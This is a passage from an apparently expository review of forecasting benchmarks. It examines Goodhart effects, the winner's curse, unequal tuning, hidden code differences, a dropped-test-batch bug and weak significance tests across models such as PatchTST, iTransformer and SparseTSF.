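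The negative relationship comes from how far candidates overshoot the threshold for selection. Suppose the threshold is a score of 3, so a candidate with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 2, and one with a goal of 0 needs at least 3. If the discrepancy follows a power law whose density falls as $x^{-3.5}$, a discrepancy that exceeds $x$ does so by $x/1.5$ on average. Among candidates that qualify, those with a goal of 1 then score 4.33 on average, and those with a goal of 0 score 5. The worse candidates score higher because the average overshoot grows with the discrepancy they need. With an exponential discrepancy, the average overshoot is the same for all candidates. With a normal one, it is smaller for candidates that need a larger discrepancy, so the better candidates still score higher.

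How soon selecting on the measure becomes harmful varies enormously. For a goal between 0 and 1 and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99. In an example where both follow power laws but the goal has the thinner tail, the harm began only at about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure is excellent, especially at the top. These results all assume that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a dependent case in which the goal falls towards its minimum, and falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner.

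Ordinary luck on a forecasting benchmark probably has thin tails, because the score averages many thousands of errors and no single error affects it much. Software bugs are a more likely source of rare, large discrepancies. Suppose that five of 1,000 models contain a bug that lets them read future values. Those five will have by far the lowest errors, although a lower error still indicates a better model among the other 995. Choosing from the top 100 would then work well, but choosing from the top five would always give a model with the bug.

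El-Mhamdi and Hoang worry more about algorithms that change their own environment, because this feedback can produce heavy tails and a test on fixed data cannot detect it. For example, a traffic forecast changes the traffic it predicts when drivers follow it. Standard benchmarks contain no such feedback because their outcomes are already recorded.

### The best of twenty equal models

When all the models are equally good, the whole of the winner's lead is luck. Take twenty such models, and suppose that their MSEs differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The lowest MSE will therefore be about 0.0037 below the average, and the lead grows slowly with the number of models:

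| Equally good models | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best one | 0.0023 | 0.0031 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 | 0.0065 |

The improvement of 0.003 that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask about is smaller than the lead that the best of twenty models would have by chance. One researcher could produce all twenty by training versions of the same model with different settings or random starting values, and then report the best. The standard deviation of 0.002 is illustrative, and the real figure will differ between datasets. The calculation also assumes that each model's luck is independent, whereas a difficult month that raises every model's error equally gives none of them an advantage.

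This kind of bias is largest when the models are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) includes a proof that real differences between candidates can only reduce the winner's luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), on systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best, gives a formula for the amount. If the twenty models also differ in true quality, again with a standard deviation of 0.002, the leader's average advantage rises to 0.0053, of which only 0.0026 is luck.

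*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a public chatbot ranking, appears to contradict this by concluding that inflation grows when the candidates differ in quality. But its formula gives the leader's whole advantage over the average candidate, including the part that is real. It also uses the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates, which gives 2.45 standard deviations for twenty models instead of 1.87.

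Luck has a larger effect if researchers report only improvements. For example, a change might raise a model's true MSE by 0.002 on a benchmark where the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. About one time in six, the change will look like an improvement, and in those cases it will seem to lower the MSE by 0.001 on average.

More test data reduces the problem, but slowly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, show that when several models are equally good, the amount luck is expected to add to the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. They estimate that luck adds about 0.9 percentage points to the leading score on one well-known software-engineering benchmark. Keeping the test items secret would not help, because a secret sample is just as noisy. Forecasting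 benchmarks also provide less evidence than their size suggests, because their test windows overlap. Two windows of 192 steps that start one step apart share 191 of them, so 1,000 such windows provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

### Overfitting, flawed metrics and leaked data

Several other problems can make a low benchmark error misleading. The closest to Goodhart's law is *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidental features of its training data and does worse on unseen data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with training error as the measure and accuracy on unseen data as the goal. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, likewise point out that deep learning by definition treats a measure as the target.

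Test data reveal ordinary overfitting, because a model that fits the training data too closely has a high test error. But when researchers keep whichever design does best on the test data, they can overfit to the test data as well, and only data from outside the benchmark can reveal that.

A metric can also be wrong from the start. MAE favoured a useless forecast of zero for rarely sold items before anyone tried to win a competition with it. Pressure to score well can increase the damage, because more people will find and use that forecast. But the score never tracked the goal, so there was no relationship between the two that pressure could break.

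*Leakage* occurs when test data end up in the training data. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers train pretrained forecasting models on huge datasets that outsiders cannot fully audit, often drawn from the same public sources as the benchmarks. A low error may then reflect memorization rather than forecasting skill. Leakage can be accidental, as when a developer downloads an archive without noticing that it includes a test set. It becomes a Goodhart effect if people include the data, or leave it unchecked, because they want a better score. The Texarkana contractors, for example, leaked the answers because their pay depended on the results.

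Finally, *the world can change*. Zhao and colleagues note that well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size during the COVID-19 lockdowns. A model from 1990 that had never been entered on a leaderboard would have struggled too.

### What would show that optimisation caused the distortion?

A true Goodhart effect differs from other errors in that the link between the score and the goal weakens as pressure on the score grows. Observing this requires separate measurements of the score, the goal and the pressure.

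*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test in simulated reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The researchers generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards and hazards, and gave each one a true reward and a range of imperfect proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing force and recorded the true reward at every level. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below a peak it had reached earlier. In the rest it never dropped, even though those proxies were also imperfect. Showing that a measure is imperfect is therefore not enough to show that optimising it does harm.

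A forecasting version could start with one model design and search through 10, 100 and 1,000 settings. After each search, the researcher would keep the version with the lowest error on the benchmark's test data and score it on data recorded later. The results would help to separate the explanations:

| What is happening | Benchmark error as the search grows | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| All gains are real | Falls | Falls by the same amount |
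| All versions are equally good | Falls | Stays the same |
| Gains are part quality, part thin-tailed luck | Falls | Falls by a constant share of the benchmark gain |
| The link weakens under pressure | Falls | Falls by a shrinking share, then levels off or rises |

The share in the third row is constant because, in the formula for normal distributions, the real fraction of a lead doesn't depend on the lead's size. A shrinking share would mean that ordinary luck isn't the only cause. The other cause could still be a natural limit, if the larger searches had already found the best settings the design allows. The researcher could check this by choosing settings on one part of the new data and scoring them on another. If those settings produced clearly better forecasts, then better settings were available and selecting by the benchmark had led the search away from them.

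The correlation between benchmark rankings and rankings on new data can mislead when it is calculated only for the leading models, because correlation falls whenever one looks only at the top of a list. With normal distributions and equal variances, score and goal have a correlation of 0.71 across all models but only 0.35 among the top 5%, even though the benchmark has not changed.

Goodhart observed that the targeted measures broke down most, which suggests a better comparison for the field as a whole. Researchers could run models from each year since Informer on the ETT data and on readings that no one has used to develop a model, taken from similar electrical transformers over the same period. If newer models' advantage over older ones is smaller on the unused data, and the shortfall grows with each year's models, the pursuit of low ETT error is the most likely cause. The yearly gains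 that Wang and colleagues tracked are not enough to test this, because they cover only the targeted datasets.

Testing for a loss of forecast value would require a different outcome, such as what a utility pays for reserve power when it follows each model's forecasts. If a given reduction in MSE saved a lot of money among early models but little or none among recent ones, that would be consistent with a Goodhart effect, provided further savings were still possible. If such reductions never saved much, MSE was a poor measure of forecast value from the start.

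## Why does almost every new model win its own comparison?

Researchers who propose a forecasting model usually compare it with earlier ones themselves, and the new model nearly always comes first. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, collected the win rates that such papers report. In their designers' comparisons, PatchTST won 87.5% of the time and TimeXer, a later Transformer, won 85.7%. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, reports the best result in 36 of 40 cases. PhaseFormer, a very small model from 2026, has the lowest or joint lowest average error on six of seven datasets in its designers' table, which Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce.

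High win rates can arise even when comparisons are fair, because researchers seldom publish a model that loses, and each new model should beat the older ones if the field is improving. A lead becomes doubtful if it disappears when someone else repeats the comparison and treats every model alike. This check needs no new data, because it only tests whether the new model has the lower benchmark error.

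### Five leading models retrained

Brigato and colleagues retrained five models: DLinear, PatchTST, TimeXer, iTransformer (a Transformer that compares whole series rather than time steps) and TimeMixer (a network that processes each series at several time scales). They used seven of the standard datasets and seven larger ones, including air-quality readings, pedestrian counts and recordings of brain activity. For each model, they searched for the best look-back window, learning rate, number of layers and width, then trained three final versions with those settings. They searched the same ranges for every model except TimeMixer, which needed too much memory at the largest sizes.

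No model won consistently. When Brigato and colleagues ranked the five together with a sixth model of their own, the five had average ranks between 3.43 and 3.71. Six equally good models would each average 3.5. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint, and the expanded 2026 version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, reaches the same conclusion.

The preprint reports more than 3,500 trained networks, only about a dozen for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, so the search may have missed better settings for some models. To check, Brigato and colleagues repeated the search independently for some of the models and datasets. The two searches led to almost the same errors, with a couple of exceptions.

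### Choosing what to count

The way a researcher summarises results can change which model wins. Across all the datasets, average MSE ranged from 0.57 for iTransformer to 0.80 for DLinear. Without MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, the range shrank to 0.48–0.51. These averages imply that DLinear's MSE on MotorImagery was between 4.5 and 5, against roughly 1.5 for iTransformer. iTransformer's average MSE was therefore 28% lower than DLinear's mostly because of one dataset, and the models were about level on the rest. These ranges exclude TimeMixer because its training failed on Exchange, which raised its average MSE to 2,408.

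The choice of forecast horizons can also change which model wins. When Brigato and colleagues left out one of the four horizons at a time, three different models took first place.

Win rates depend on what counts as one comparison. Merging four similar datasets into one and averaging the errors over horizons raises iTransformer's win rate from 33.3% to 71.4%. For example, a model that loses narrowly on three similar datasets and wins by a wide margin on a fourth goes from one win in four to one win in one when its errors are averaged across them.

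Researchers also choose which models to compare theirs against. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would have had the lowest average error in the full comparison. Brigato and colleagues note that recent papers tend to leave out N-BEATS, an older neural network, even though it ranked among the top three methods in a large 2024 benchmark.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets alone could improve a method's rank. They ran 13 methods, from exponential smoothing to Informer, on 13 datasets and looked for the selection of datasets that most favoured each method. With four datasets, a typical number in published studies, six methods could come first and ten could place in the top three. With three datasets, seven could come first. Informer's rank varied widely between datasets, but it could still come first on a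 well-chosen set of five.

This shows what a researcher could do, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues searched the 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13 for the most flattering one. Most papers on long-horizon forecasting use the same nine datasets, which leaves less room to choose. But Roque and colleagues count accidental selection as cherry-picking, and a small sample of datasets can mislead an honest researcher too. They estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

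### Unequal tuning

Running a rival model with default settings can inflate its error. On Weather, at a horizon of 96 steps, Brigato and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.198 for DLinear with the common default settings and 0.168 after searching for better settings, which is 15% lower. An earlier benchmark had found a reduction of about 10% in the same way.

Much of the difference probably comes from the look-back window. TSLib gives every model 96 past steps by default to keep the comparison fair. But DLinear's designers had warned that with fewer than 336 steps it underfits, missing patterns it could have learned. Identical settings therefore put some models at a known disadvantage. It would be fairer to give every model the same opportunity to find good settings.

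*Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) applied that rule to six model designs, most of them in two versions. One version forecasts each series from its own past alone, and the other also uses the rest of the series in the dataset. The first kind did best with a 96-step lookback window in 11% of cases, while the second did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55%. A benchmark fixed at 96 steps therefore favours models that combine series.

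Changing the window can even reverse a ranking. With 96 past steps on Weather, the version of Crossformer (another Transformer) that combines series beat the corresponding version of TimeMixer, but with 336 it lost. Abdelmalak and colleagues also describe a paper whose authors tried several windows for their own method, IRPA, but used only 96 steps for every rival.

Giving a model a longer window of past data doesn't always reduce its error. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the published results of CycleNet-Linear, a linear model that learns a repeating cycle. On Traffic, its average MSE fell from 0.486 with 96 past steps to 0.406 with 720. On ETTh1, it was lowest with 336 steps, at 0.416, and rose to 0.430 with 720. They point out that the effect of the window is often larger than the gap between competing models.

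These choices affect published figures. On the ETT datasets, the iTransformer paper reported an average MSE of 0.383 and the PatchTST paper reported 0.338, a gap of 0.045 that suggests PatchTST is far ahead. When Brigato and colleagues ran a search that included the window, their best results were 0.342 for iTransformer and 0.332 for PatchTST, which reduced the gap to 0.010.

### Differences hidden in the code

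Two models with the same look-back window and equally careful tuning can still differ in ways that have little to do with the idea a paper is promoting. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) tested several such differences.

Many forecasting networks apply the same parameters to every series in a dataset. Some also have a few parameters for each series, such as each of the 321 clients in the Electricity dataset, which lets them learn each client's usage patterns. But such a model has no values for those parameters when a client wasn't in the training data. Moretti and colleagues found parameters of this kind in the part of TimeMixer's code that rescales the data, and they say that papers often don't discuss this design choice.

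Removing them raised TimeMixer's MSE on Electricity from 0.151 to 0.180, at a horizon of 96 steps. iTransformer has no such parameters in its original design, so Moretti and colleagues added some. Their results show how a comparison of the original designs can go wrong:

| Which models have series-specific parameters | Electricity: TimeMixer | Electricity: iTransformer | Weather: TimeMixer | Weather: iTransformer |
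|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer only (original designs) | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.170 |
| Both | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| Neither | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.170 |

With the original designs, TimeMixer wins on both datasets. When both models have the extra parameters, or neither does, iTransformer wins on both. TimeMixer's lead in the first row therefore comes from only one model having the extra parameters, not from TimeMixer's way of combining time scales.

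The parameters don't always help. They made almost no difference to TimeMixer on Traffic or on Solar, a set of readings from solar power plants, and they made iTransformer worse on Traffic. Researchers therefore can't correct published results by subtracting a standard amount.

Models can also differ in their inputs, which is another hidden difference. iTransformer's original code gives it the date and time as well as the past values, while PatchTST's does not. On Solar, this extra input accounted for nearly all of iTransformer's apparent lead. iTransformer had an MSE of 0.197 with the date and time, against 0.225 for PatchTST without them. When both models had the date and time, their errors were 0.197 and 0.196. When neither did, they were 0.221 and 0.225.

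A model can win a comparison even when its most prominent component contributes nothing. Moretti and colleagues also replaced the attention layer in iTransformer, which compares series with one another, with a plain feedforward layer. The error on Solar fell from 0.208 to 0.194 and changed by no more than 0.003 on the other three datasets. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite a similar result for forecasters built on language models. When researchers removed the language model from three of these forecasters, or replaced it with a single attention layer, accuracy did not fall and often improved.

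To make such differences visible, Moretti and colleagues propose a *forecasting model card*, a short form that designers would publish with a model. It records the following:

- the input window, how the model handles missing values, and whether it can forecast series it has never seen;
- which parameters the series share and which belong to a single series;
- how the designers rescale the data, and any extra inputs such as the calendar;
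- the components that process time and, if there are any, those that link different series, with their computing costs.

Such cards could have shown readers that TimeMixer has series-specific parameters and iTransformer has none. But a card describes only the model. It has no field for how many settings the researchers tried for each rival or how many times they trained each model, so it would not have exposed DLinear's poor settings.

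Moretti and colleagues discuss the objection that fair contests between whole models are enough, since the M competitions advanced forecasting that way. They reply that such contests are brittle and don't explain why a model wins. A researcher designing the next model needs that explanation to avoid wasting effort on copying the wrong component, but a company choosing a model for its own data only needs to know which complete system forecasts best.

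### The missing test windows

The bug that later models inherited from Informer's code is a simpler source of distortion. To save time, software scores test windows in batches, for example 32 at once. The number of windows is rarely an exact multiple of the batch size, so the last batch is usually incomplete. The bug drops that batch in testing, which leaves out the same windows every time. Dropping it does little harm in training, because the software shuffles the windows and leaves out different ones on each pass.

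*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) lists 2,785 test windows for ETTh1, which is the number at a horizon of 96 steps. The losses at different batch sizes would then be:

| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows dropped | 1 | 33 | 97 | 225 |
| Share of the test data | 0.04% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |

Small datasets lose a larger share of their test windows. The same study has only 98 test windows for Illness, so a batch size of 64 would drop 34 of them, more than a third.

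If the software reads the windows in date order, the missing ones are the latest, and these may be the hardest because they are furthest from the training data. If the last 225 windows of ETTh1 had twice the average error of the rest, dropping them would lower the reported MSE by 7.5%.

If all the models use the same batch size, the bug drops the same windows for each, so the comparison is still fair but covers a slightly shorter period. It becomes unfair when researchers use different batch sizes, or copy a rival's number from a paper that scored a different set of windows. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that S-Mamba's code has the faulty setting but tests one window at a time, so it loses none. SparseTSF's developers published results for their small linear model from before and after the correction, and Ait Yahia and colleagues advise readers who compare papers to use only the corrected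 results.

### How the effects compare with the reported gains

A model's error varies between training runs even when every setting is the same, because training starts from random values. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, reports an MSE of 0.1525 ± 0.0024 on the Weather dataset across random seeds, which set those values. Differences of 0.002 or 0.003 between models on that dataset could therefore be luck.

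Many comparisons don't show how much the results depend on the random seed. The *ReNF* paper (2025), which introduces a neural forecaster, searches for the best look-back window for every model in its main comparison. This removes one large source of bias. But the paper uses a single fixed seed for all its experiments, so others can reproduce the numbers exactly but can't tell how much they would change with a different seed.

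The choices described above can have much larger effects than the seed:

| What changes | Model and dataset | MSE | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | PatchTST, Weather | 0.1525 ± 0.0024 | ±1.6% |
| Calendar inputs added | PatchTST, Solar | 0.225 to 0.196 | −13% |
| Settings searched | DLinear, Weather | 0.198 to 0.168 | −15% |
| Series-specific parameters added | TimeMixer, Electricity | 0.180 to 0.151 | −16% |
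| Look-back window lengthened from 96 to 720 | CycleNet-Linear, Traffic | 0.486 to 0.406 | −16% |

These are among the larger effects in each study, and the same change may have no effect on another dataset. But four of the five exceed the yearly improvements of 3.5% to 7.8% that Wang and colleagues measured on ETT from 2023 to 2025. A new model with a better window or an extra input can therefore appear to be a year or more ahead of its rivals even if the design it is named for is no improvement.

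### Does "no champion" mean that the models are equal?

Brigato and colleagues recommend statistical tests to guard against false claims. To demonstrate the tests, they built iPatch, a hybrid of iTransformer and PatchTST, and compared it with the other five models. iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, so by the field's usual standards they could have presented it as a new leader.

They then applied a Friedman test, which measures how far the average ranks differ from those of equally good models. For $k$ models on $N$ datasets, with average ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

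$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

A comparison of six models' ranks across 14 datasets gave a test statistic of 1.14, with a p-value of 0.95. If the models were equally good, their ranks would differ at least this much 95% of the time. Brigato and colleagues conclude that there is no real champion.

This result doesn't prove that the models are equal. With 14 datasets, the statistic must exceed about 11 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If one model were better and the other five were level, the better one would need an average rank of about 2.0 to reach that threshold. A model that came first on seven datasets and averaged fourth on the other seven would have an average rank of 2.5, and the test would not detect it. Ranks also ignore the size of a difference, so iTransformer's large advantage on MotorImagery counts the same as a win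 by 0.001. The test gives good evidence that none of the six models dominates the others, but it could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

The comparisons of pairs have similar limits. Brigato and colleagues used a sign test, which counts the datasets on which one model beats another. They report one significant result: iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, with a p-value of 0.05. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven between equal models, in either direction, is

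$$2\times\frac{364+91+14+1}{2^{14}} \approx 0.057,$$

which narrowly misses the 5% level.

It was also one of 15 possible pairs among six models. If the 15 comparisons were independent and all the models were equal, there would be a 59% chance that at least one pair split 11 to 3 or more unevenly. They aren't independent, because each model appears in five of them, but the calculation shows how easily chance can produce such a result. But iPatch was designed as an improvement on iTransformer, so this pair was the natural one to test and perhaps needs no correction for the other 14. Even without a correction, the evidence is borderline, and iTransformer had the better average MSE, at 0.570 against 0.604.

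A sign test on so few datasets also misses real differences. With 14 datasets, one model must win at least 12 for the result to be significant. A model that was truly better on three-quarters of all datasets would do that only 28% of the time. The 14 datasets also provide less evidence than 14 independent ones would, because ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same transformer at different intervals, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2.

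Models can still differ after careful tuning. Abdelmalak and colleagues ran 20 search trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, and averaged results over five seeds. PatchTST had the best average rank among ten model versions on seven standard datasets, at 2.14. A Friedman test on their table gives a statistic of about 25 and a p-value of about 0.003, so the ten versions clearly did not perform equally, partly because Crossformer did badly. PatchTST only narrowly beat the runner-up, a simpler network called TSMixer. It won on four datasets, lost on two and tied on one, and its average MSE was 1.6% lower.

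PatchTST's lead also depends on the datasets. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested the models on six simulated systems whose variables strongly influence one another, such as a double pendulum. Crossformer, one of the weakest models on the standard datasets, did best on these systems. On the 14 datasets that Brigato and colleagues used, PatchTST's average rank was 3.5, exactly in the middle.

Some differences between models remain when they are treated equally. Three research groups with different set-ups found that PatchTST forecasts the Traffic dataset better than linear models do. Moretti and colleagues gave PatchTST and DLinear the same window and inputs, and measured MSEs of 0.345 and 0.407. Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned each model separately and measured 0.388 and 0.426. PhaseFormer's designers matched the windows and also found PatchTST ahead of three small linear models. But PatchTST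 dates from 2022, so these results give little support to the later models that were claimed to beat it.

### Unfair comparison and optimising the metric

All these studies examine the benchmark itself, so they bear only indirectly on Goodhart's law. An unfair comparison misleads readers about which model has the lower benchmark error. Optimising the metric, in contrast, can produce a model that really does have the lowest benchmark error, but this advantage doesn't carry over to new data or doesn't help the people who use the forecasts.

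Either problem can occur without the other. DLinear with a 96-step window would look worse than it is even if MSE measured usefulness perfectly. And even if every research group tuned all the rival models carefully, the groups could still be competing to produce forecasts that flatten the peaks a utility needs to see.

Pressure to win may cause unfair comparisons, as in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but it isn't the only explanation. TSLib's developers set the common 96-step window to make comparisons fair, memory limits forced Brigato and colleagues to restrict TimeMixer's search, and many researchers probably didn't know that the code they inherited dropped a batch. None of the studies compares papers written under more and less pressure, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from competition.

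The two problems also need different tests. Rerunning the models on the same test data, with equal tuning and the same inputs, can expose an unfair comparison. But if a model still leads, as PatchTST does on Traffic, the rerun cannot show whether it forecasts better in general or closely fits that dataset. That depends partly on which patterns the standard datasets contain.

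## What do the standard datasets reward?

Most of the standard datasets for long-horizon forecasting record human routines or the weather, so they follow daily, weekly or yearly cycles. Saqur and colleagues argue that these cycles explain much of the benchmark scores. Because the cycles continue from the training data into the test data, a model can score well by learning and repeating them. Simple methods can do this about as well as deep networks, and success at it is weak evidence that a model can forecast series that change in other ways.

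Part of their evidence is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by a number of steps. It often peaks at about 24 steps in the hourly ETT data and about 96 in the 15-minute data, which is one day in both cases. But the training and test data match less closely than Saqur and colleagues suggest. In ETTh1, the main period marked on their plots is the same in both for only three of the seven series. In Weather, the temperature peak is at 141 steps in training and 140 in testing, close to the 144 steps in a day, but the wind speed peak moves from 4 to 102.

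### Separating the cycle from the rest

The small linear model SparseTSF shows how far a stable cycle can take a forecaster. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseTSF*, treat a series as the sum of a repeating part and a remainder,

$$X(t) = P(t) + T(t), \qquad P(t) = P(t+w),$$

where $w$ is the period, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. To forecast 720 hours from the previous 720, the model works as follows:

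1. It subtracts the average of the look-back window, then adds to each value a weighted sum of the 25 values centred on it, so that no hour depends on a single reading.
2. It splits the window into 24 short series, one for each hour of the day, with 30 daily values in each.
3. It forecasts the next 30 values of each short series with a single 30-by-30 grid of weights, which all 24 share.
4. It puts the forecasts back in time order and restores the average.

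The grid has 900 weights and the smoothing step has 25, so the model has 925 parameters, compared with more than half a million for an ordinary linear model.

One grid can serve every hour because the repeating part is constant within each short series. Suppose demand at 9:00 on three successive days is 50, 52 and 54, and demand at 3:00 is 20, 22 and 24. The rule "twice the latest value minus the one before" gives 56 and 26, which continues both trends. In general, if the weights $a_i$ sum to one, then

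$$\sum_i a_i\,(P + T_i) = P + \sum_i a_i T_i.$$

The cycle passes through unchanged, and the weights only have to forecast the remainder.

In the main comparison by Lin and colleagues, SparseTSF came first or second at every horizon on ETTh1, ETTh2, Electricity and Traffic. They also trained it on Electricity, which records the electricity use of 321 clients, and tested it on ETTh1, which contains readings from one transformer. The two datasets share a daily cycle, and the model's average MSE on ETTh1 was 0.414, only 5% higher than the 0.394 it reached after training on ETTh1 itself.

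### Copying a cycle and estimating it

The simplest way to use a cycle is to copy the last one, as the seasonal naive forecast does. Ait Yahia and colleagues compared this with two linear models fitted by least squares, one that shares weights across the cycle as SparseTSF does (but without the smoothing) and one with no restrictions. These are the MSEs for a horizon of 96 steps:

| Dataset | Naive forecast | Shared weights (parameters) | Unrestricted (69,120 parameters) |
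|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.512 | 0.371 (120) | 0.373 |
| Electricity | 0.321 | 0.140 (120) | 0.133 |
| Traffic | 1.217 | 0.393 (120) | 0.385 |
| Weather | 0.317 | 0.214 (30) | 0.168 |
| Exchange | 0.081 | 0.105 (120) | 0.084 |

The naive forecast repeats the last day, except on Exchange, where it repeats the last value. On the three hourly datasets, a model with 120 parameters does almost as well as one with 69,120. Restricting the model this way hurts accuracy on Weather, partly because a horizon of 96 ten-minute steps is shorter than a day, so the model has to use an eight-hour cycle that doesn't match the data.

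Copying the last day does much worse than either fitted model on every dataset with a cycle. Saqur and colleagues write that a seasonal naive forecast can reach a surprisingly low MSE on such data, but these results don't support that. One reason is that copying adds yesterday's noise to today's. If each value is a fixed daily pattern plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, copying yesterday gives an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, while averaging the same hour over 30 days gives about $1.03\sigma^2$. On Traffic, copying Friday also predicts a rush hour on Saturday, when there isn't one. Copying the previous week would avoid that mistake.

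The standard datasets therefore reward a model for estimating the cycle from many past examples and adjusting it to the current level. That takes some statistical skill but very few parameters.

### From linear models to language models

The first prominent sign that simple models were enough came from *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which tested single-layer linear models. These models forecast each value as a weighted sum of the values in the look-back window. The best known, DLinear, first splits the window into a moving average and a remainder. According to Saqur and colleagues, the linear models beat the leading Transformers of the time on all nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin. In the figures Lin and colleagues reproduce for Traffic, DLinear has an average MSE of 0.433 and Autoformer 0.628. Part of that gap comes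 from DLinear's longer window, which is 336 steps against Autoformer's 96.

Saqur and colleagues tested an even older statistical method, the classical autoregressive (AR) model. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones, then uses that prediction to predict the one after. They ran it on the four ETT datasets and compared the results with published ones. AR's average MSE was 3% to 5% lower than that of TimeMixer++, a deep network from 2025, on three of the datasets, and the two tied on ETTh2. But LLM4TS, a forecaster built on a language model, beat AR by 1% to 4% on three of the four.

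Their table exaggerates AR's advantage over some rivals because it combines results from papers with different set-ups. On ETTh1, it lists an average MSE of 0.507 for PatchTST and 0.396 for AR, which is 22% lower. Lin and colleagues report 0.413 for PatchTST, which reduces AR's lead to 4%, and their figures put PatchTST ahead on ETTh2. AR is still a strong competitor on these datasets, and it takes almost no compute to run.

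The standard datasets may also be a poor test of forecasters built on language models. In the 2024 tests by Mingtian Tan and colleagues, removing the language model often didn't make the forecasts worse. Saqur and colleagues report that pretraining on text also gave no significant advantage when there was little data to train on. These results are evidence against using a language model for this task, but they don't show whether one could help elsewhere. If 925 parameters capture most of what can be predicted, a larger model can do only slightly better. Saqur and colleagues accept that language models might help by using written information, such as news, which the standard datasets don't include.

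Later models have regained some ground. PatchTST slightly outperformed DLinear on most datasets, as Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*, note. PhaseFormer, from 2026, splits a series by position in the cycle as SparseTSF does, but adds a non-linear network that combines information from different hours of the day. Its designers ran several models with the same window of 720 steps, and Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce the average MSEs:

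| Dataset | SparseTSF | PatchTST | iTransformer | PhaseFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.403 |
| Electricity | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| Weather | 0.243 | 0.223 | 0.233 | 0.223 |
| Traffic | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.386 |

PhaseFormer's error is less than 1% below SparseTSF's on ETTh1, but 5% to 8% below on the other three. On Traffic, sharing weights across the cycle raises a linear model's error by at most 2%, so most of PhaseFormer's gain there probably comes from patterns that no linear model can represent. Deep networks can therefore still beat simple models on some of the standard datasets, though by much less than the early comparisons with Informer and Autoformer suggest.

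### Exchange rates, where the last value is hard to beat

Exchange, the dataset of daily currency rates, has no stable cycle. In the comparison by Ait Yahia and colleagues, repeating the last value had a lower error than both linear models at a horizon of 96 days. Its lead grew at 720 days, with an MSE of 0.810 against 0.916 for the unrestricted model. Eefsen and colleagues were surprised that repeating the last value also beat every model at short horizons in the 2022 results of Zeng and colleagues.

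The usual explanation is that exchange rates behave much like a random walk. If traders have already acted on all public information, the next change depends on news that nobody has yet, so the best forecast is the current rate. A model that finds patterns in past changes is then mostly fitting noise, which makes its forecasts worse.

Researchers who compare neural networks only with one another won't notice this. Saqur and colleagues recall a series of papers on long-horizon forecasting, including forecasts of exchange rates two years ahead, that never tested a naive forecast. A naive forecast would have beaten all the networks those papers tested.

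The Exchange test set is also small, at about 1,500 days. Only two 720-day horizons fit in it without overlapping, so a ranking at that horizon depends on how eight currencies moved during one short period.

### Easy and hard stretches in one average

Even within a dataset, some stretches are much easier to forecast than others, and an average error depends on how many of each the test data contain. Suppose model A has an MSE of 0.20 on easy windows and 2.00 on hard ones, while model B has 0.22 and 1.80:

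| Share of hard windows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.290 | 0.299 |
| 10% | 0.380 | 0.378 |
| 30% | 0.740 | 0.694 |

Models A and B score almost equally when one window in ten is hard. The same model A scores better than B when fewer windows are hard, and worse when more are.

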